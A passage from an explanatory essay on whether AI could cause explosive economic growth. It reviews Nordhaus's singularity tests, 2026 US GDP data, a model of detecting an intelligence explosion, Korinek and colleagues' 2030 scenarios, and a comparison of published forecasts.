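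In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu's opponent warns that a model becomes less reliable the further it gets from the conditions it was built for, because simplifications that were harmless under those conditions may start to matter. Besiroglu replies by citing past accelerations. These make another acceleration more plausible, but they don't show that today's equations describe it correctly.

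The nine objections are more serious together than one at a time. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, "very unlikely" means 5%, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI can do nearly all human work, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They argue that the obstacles tend to succeed or fail together at blocking growth, because AI that could solve one would probably help with the others. This is persuasive for engineering problems, but less so for laws and consumer choices, which greater intelligence may not change. Their estimate covers the rest of the century, so it is compatible with Moll and Imas's doubts about the next 15 years.

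## Is growth accelerating now, and what do forecasters expect?

Forecasts for the rest of the century are hard to check, but some growth models predict what should change first. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used one such model to work out which statistics should change as explosive growth approaches, then looked for those changes in US data.

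### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers is fixed and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment) is 1.25. When this elasticity is above 1, firms can keep replacing labour with ever cheaper computing, so capital earns a growing share of income. Growth then accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

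Nordhaus's "singularity" is a sharp speed-up in growth, and output in this model stays finite at every date. Once capital earns nearly all income, output grows roughly double-exponentially, but capital's share rises slowly before then. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, effective capital per worker has to grow about 7,800-fold, which takes 73 years at 13% a year.

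| Quantity | If a singularity is near | Nordhaus's finding | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowing | unclear |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | rising slowly | higher than in 1980 |
| Capital relative to output | rises | falling slowly | possibly rising |
| Price of capital | falls faster and faster | no speed-up | unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rises towards 100% | rising slowly | probably rising |
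| Wage growth | speeds up | slowing | little effect of AI so far |

Hanson says that four of the six quantities were moving opposite to the model's prediction, and that the two shares were moving as predicted, but slowly. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity would not arrive before 2100.

This conclusion is extrapolated from trends that predate the current generation of AI. The wage test also works only if people stay useful as machines improve. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse as full automation approaches, so weak wage growth would not show that explosive growth was far away.

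### What the US figures show

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. In 2025, the rate was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, so one fast quarter is weak evidence of the trend. The government's first estimate for the latest quarter was 3.4%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

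Investment in AI contributed a lot to growth. In the first estimate, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and spending on software at 9.6%. But building a data centre counts as output straight away, whether or not the AI in it ever makes anyone more productive. We would therefore see the same pattern in the early years of a machine-labour economy and in an ordinary investment bubble.

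牛 (2026) writes in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that many of the chips come from Asia, which helps explain why net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 4.2%, which 牛 attributes mainly to high-income households, who had gained from rising share prices.

Productivity, or output per hour, is a better test than total output, because hiring more people to build data centres can raise output without raising productivity. Fast output growth would therefore meet the first of Nordhaus's tests only if productivity growth also sped up and stayed fast for years.

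Capital's share of income was rising long before today's AI. Korinek and colleagues note that the US labour share fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Economists have blamed that fall on causes such as foreign competition and the growing power of large firms. These may still be lowering the labour share, so a further fall would not have to come from AI.

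The evidence on the other tests is indirect. Business investment is growing much faster than output, which would eventually raise capital relative to output. The price of information capital is hard to judge because better algorithms also make AI cheaper, and official price statistics may largely miss this. On wages, Korinek and colleagues report that AI has had little effect on the labour market as a whole so far, though the evidence on starting pay in the most exposed occupations is mixed.

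There is also little sign that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and points to customer service, where employment has barely changed. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does.

### Why early acceleration is hard to detect

A real change in trend growth can take years to detect in quarterly figures. Suppose quarterly growth typically differs from the trend by about 2 percentage points, as it has since early 2025. If trend growth jumped from 2% to 5%, average growth would be significantly above 2%, at the 5% level, within two quarters. A jump to 3% would take about four years to detect. If trend growth rose from 2% by 0.2 percentage points a year, the average would take about seven years to be significantly above 2%, and by then trend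 growth would have reached 3.5%.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for a software intelligence explosion. In its model, AI improves in separate steps, called ideas. Each idea raises the AI's capability by the same factor. The waiting times between ideas are random, but a more capable AI finds the next idea sooner on average. The model assumes that chips and data never run short.

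In the main example, capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months, and r, the returns to software research, is about 1.4. If each idea doubles capability, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months due to chance alone.

Li and colleagues then ask how soon an observer could tell this process from steady progress. They assume the observer sees every idea arrive and knows both the initial pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Even with this information, the observer needs to see nine ideas to keep the chance of error below 5%. The ninth arrives after 17.3 months on average, when only 1.7 months remain before the explosion.

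Acceleration is hard to detect at first. The expected gaps between the first few ideas are 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, but waiting times vary so randomly that gaps could easily shrink this much even if progress were steady.

Smaller steps would give more warning. If each idea improved capability by 1%, the observer could decide after about 6.6 months, with ten months still to go. Growth in a whole economy also consists of many small improvements, but nobody can count them as they arrive. Li and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrations. A real observer would also have other evidence, such as how much research AI was doing inside the laboratories.

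### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy in 2030, rather than trying to detect a trend. Their model divides work into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. It assumes AI can do tasks only in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

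The first five rows of the table are assumptions or follow directly from them, and the rest are results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
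| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario therefore requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

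It also needs enormous investment. Productivity is 13% higher than it would be without AI, and most of the rest of the increase in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so investors would have to add nearly two more years' worth by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. Even so, 15% growth by 2030 is hard to believe, however good the AI is by then.

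The 15% growth rate also applies only during a transition, because this source of growth would run out once AI did all the cognitive work it could. Faster research adds very little in the model, because physical tasks hold it back and new discoveries don't help to automate more work, so the model can't produce a singularity. The extreme scenario may therefore overstate growth in 2030 and understate what could follow.

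Anthropic, which published the paper through its own research institute, sells AI and so gains if people believe that AI will transform the economy. The estimate of how much work AI now affects also comes from the use of its own model, Claude. These are reasons for caution about the choice of scenarios. But the paper lists all its assumptions and gives no scenario a probability, and readers can try their own numbers in the online tool *What will our economic future look like?*

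Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median answers put GDP about 8% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but opinions varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

Current data can't show which scenario is closest, because almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far could mean that AI will have modest effects, or that much larger ones have only just begun.

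### From 0.07% to 30% a year

Published forecasts differ even more than these scenarios. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts reaches nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than the world economy now produces in a decade.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen forecasts made between 2023 and 2025. They come from academic economists such as Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, from Epoch AI, and from institutions including Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD. The table shows half of them.

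| Forecast | Growth from AI, points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | firms profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | gains depend on each industry's exposure and adoption |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
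| Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 2023 | 2.8 | cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | heavy investment lets AI automate most tasks within two decades |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, Goldman Sachs's is for output per worker, and the last two are total growth rates rather than additions to normal growth. But the forecasts differ by more than these definitions can explain. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) calculates that the top figure in the OECD's range would make the US economy 13% larger after ten years, a gain of about $4 trillion.

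The lower forecasts differ from the higher ones mainly in their estimates of how much work AI will change and how much it will save on that work. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with 20% of tasks. He expects firms to find it profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts labour costs on them by 27%, and labour earns a little under 60% of income, productivity rises by 0.7% over the ten years. The same kind of calculation gives about 14%, twenty times as much, with the inputs of the extreme scenario, so different inputs alone can explain the gap between Acemoglu's result and that of Anthropic's economists.

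The two highest forecasts rest on a different theory, in which investment can multiply machine workers. They also show what is possible more than what is likely. GATE assumes that a planner invests the amount that is best for society, which would have been about $25 trillion in 2025, close to the yearly output of the United States. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

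### Why forecasters disagree even about the same AI

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal but don't expect this to change economic growth much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey that included economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). On average, economists put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). But they predicted that US output and productivity growth would stay close to historical trends.

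The economists gave a 14% chance to the most rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the experts in the survey expected annual growth of only about 4%. They disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, not about how capable AI would become. The survey ended in February 2026, and economists might now think rapid progress more likely, but that alone would not bring their growth forecasts much closer to 20% or 30%.

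Part of the explanation is how quickly people will adopt AI. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect. If they used the same AI for only 20% of that work, the direct productivity gain would fall from about 14% to 5%. Economists have good reasons to expect slow adoption, as happened with electricity. Technologists can reply that people have taken up AI much faster than electricity, and that AI could help firms install and use it. AI can also do a task well in a test without doing it reliably at work, and Acemoglu complains that it still needs "detailed babysitting".

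Forecasters also disagree about whether AI is more like a tool or a worker. Those who see it as a tool estimate how much time it saves, which gives a one-off gain, while those who see it as a worker ask how many copies investors can build, which can give lasting growth. A forecast based on today's office software can be right about the next five years and still leave out the lasting growth that AI workers could bring.

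Even forecasters who treat AI as a worker can disagree about how long weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit output, will last. Coey thinks weak links are the main reason forecasters are divided, and cites Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, in which output is only about 4% higher by 2040.

Some of the disagreement is only about dates. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will pass 10% within 15 years, whereas Roodman's median date for the singularity is 2047 and Davidson's estimates cover the whole century. Someone could, without contradiction, expect growth of 4% in the 2030s and explosive growth in the 2060s.

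Epoch AI finds it hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is almost certain. When its researchers added obstacles such as labour market frictions and investor uncertainty to the GATE model, growth slowed less than they had expected. This weakens the argument that realistic obstacles would prevent a large acceleration, but the result covers only the obstacles they included.

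Firms that already use capable AI could provide earlier evidence than national statistics. If AI is mainly a tool, their output should rise roughly in line with the hours it saves, then level off. If AI is more like a worker, they should be able to keep expanding by running more of it, without hiring more people.
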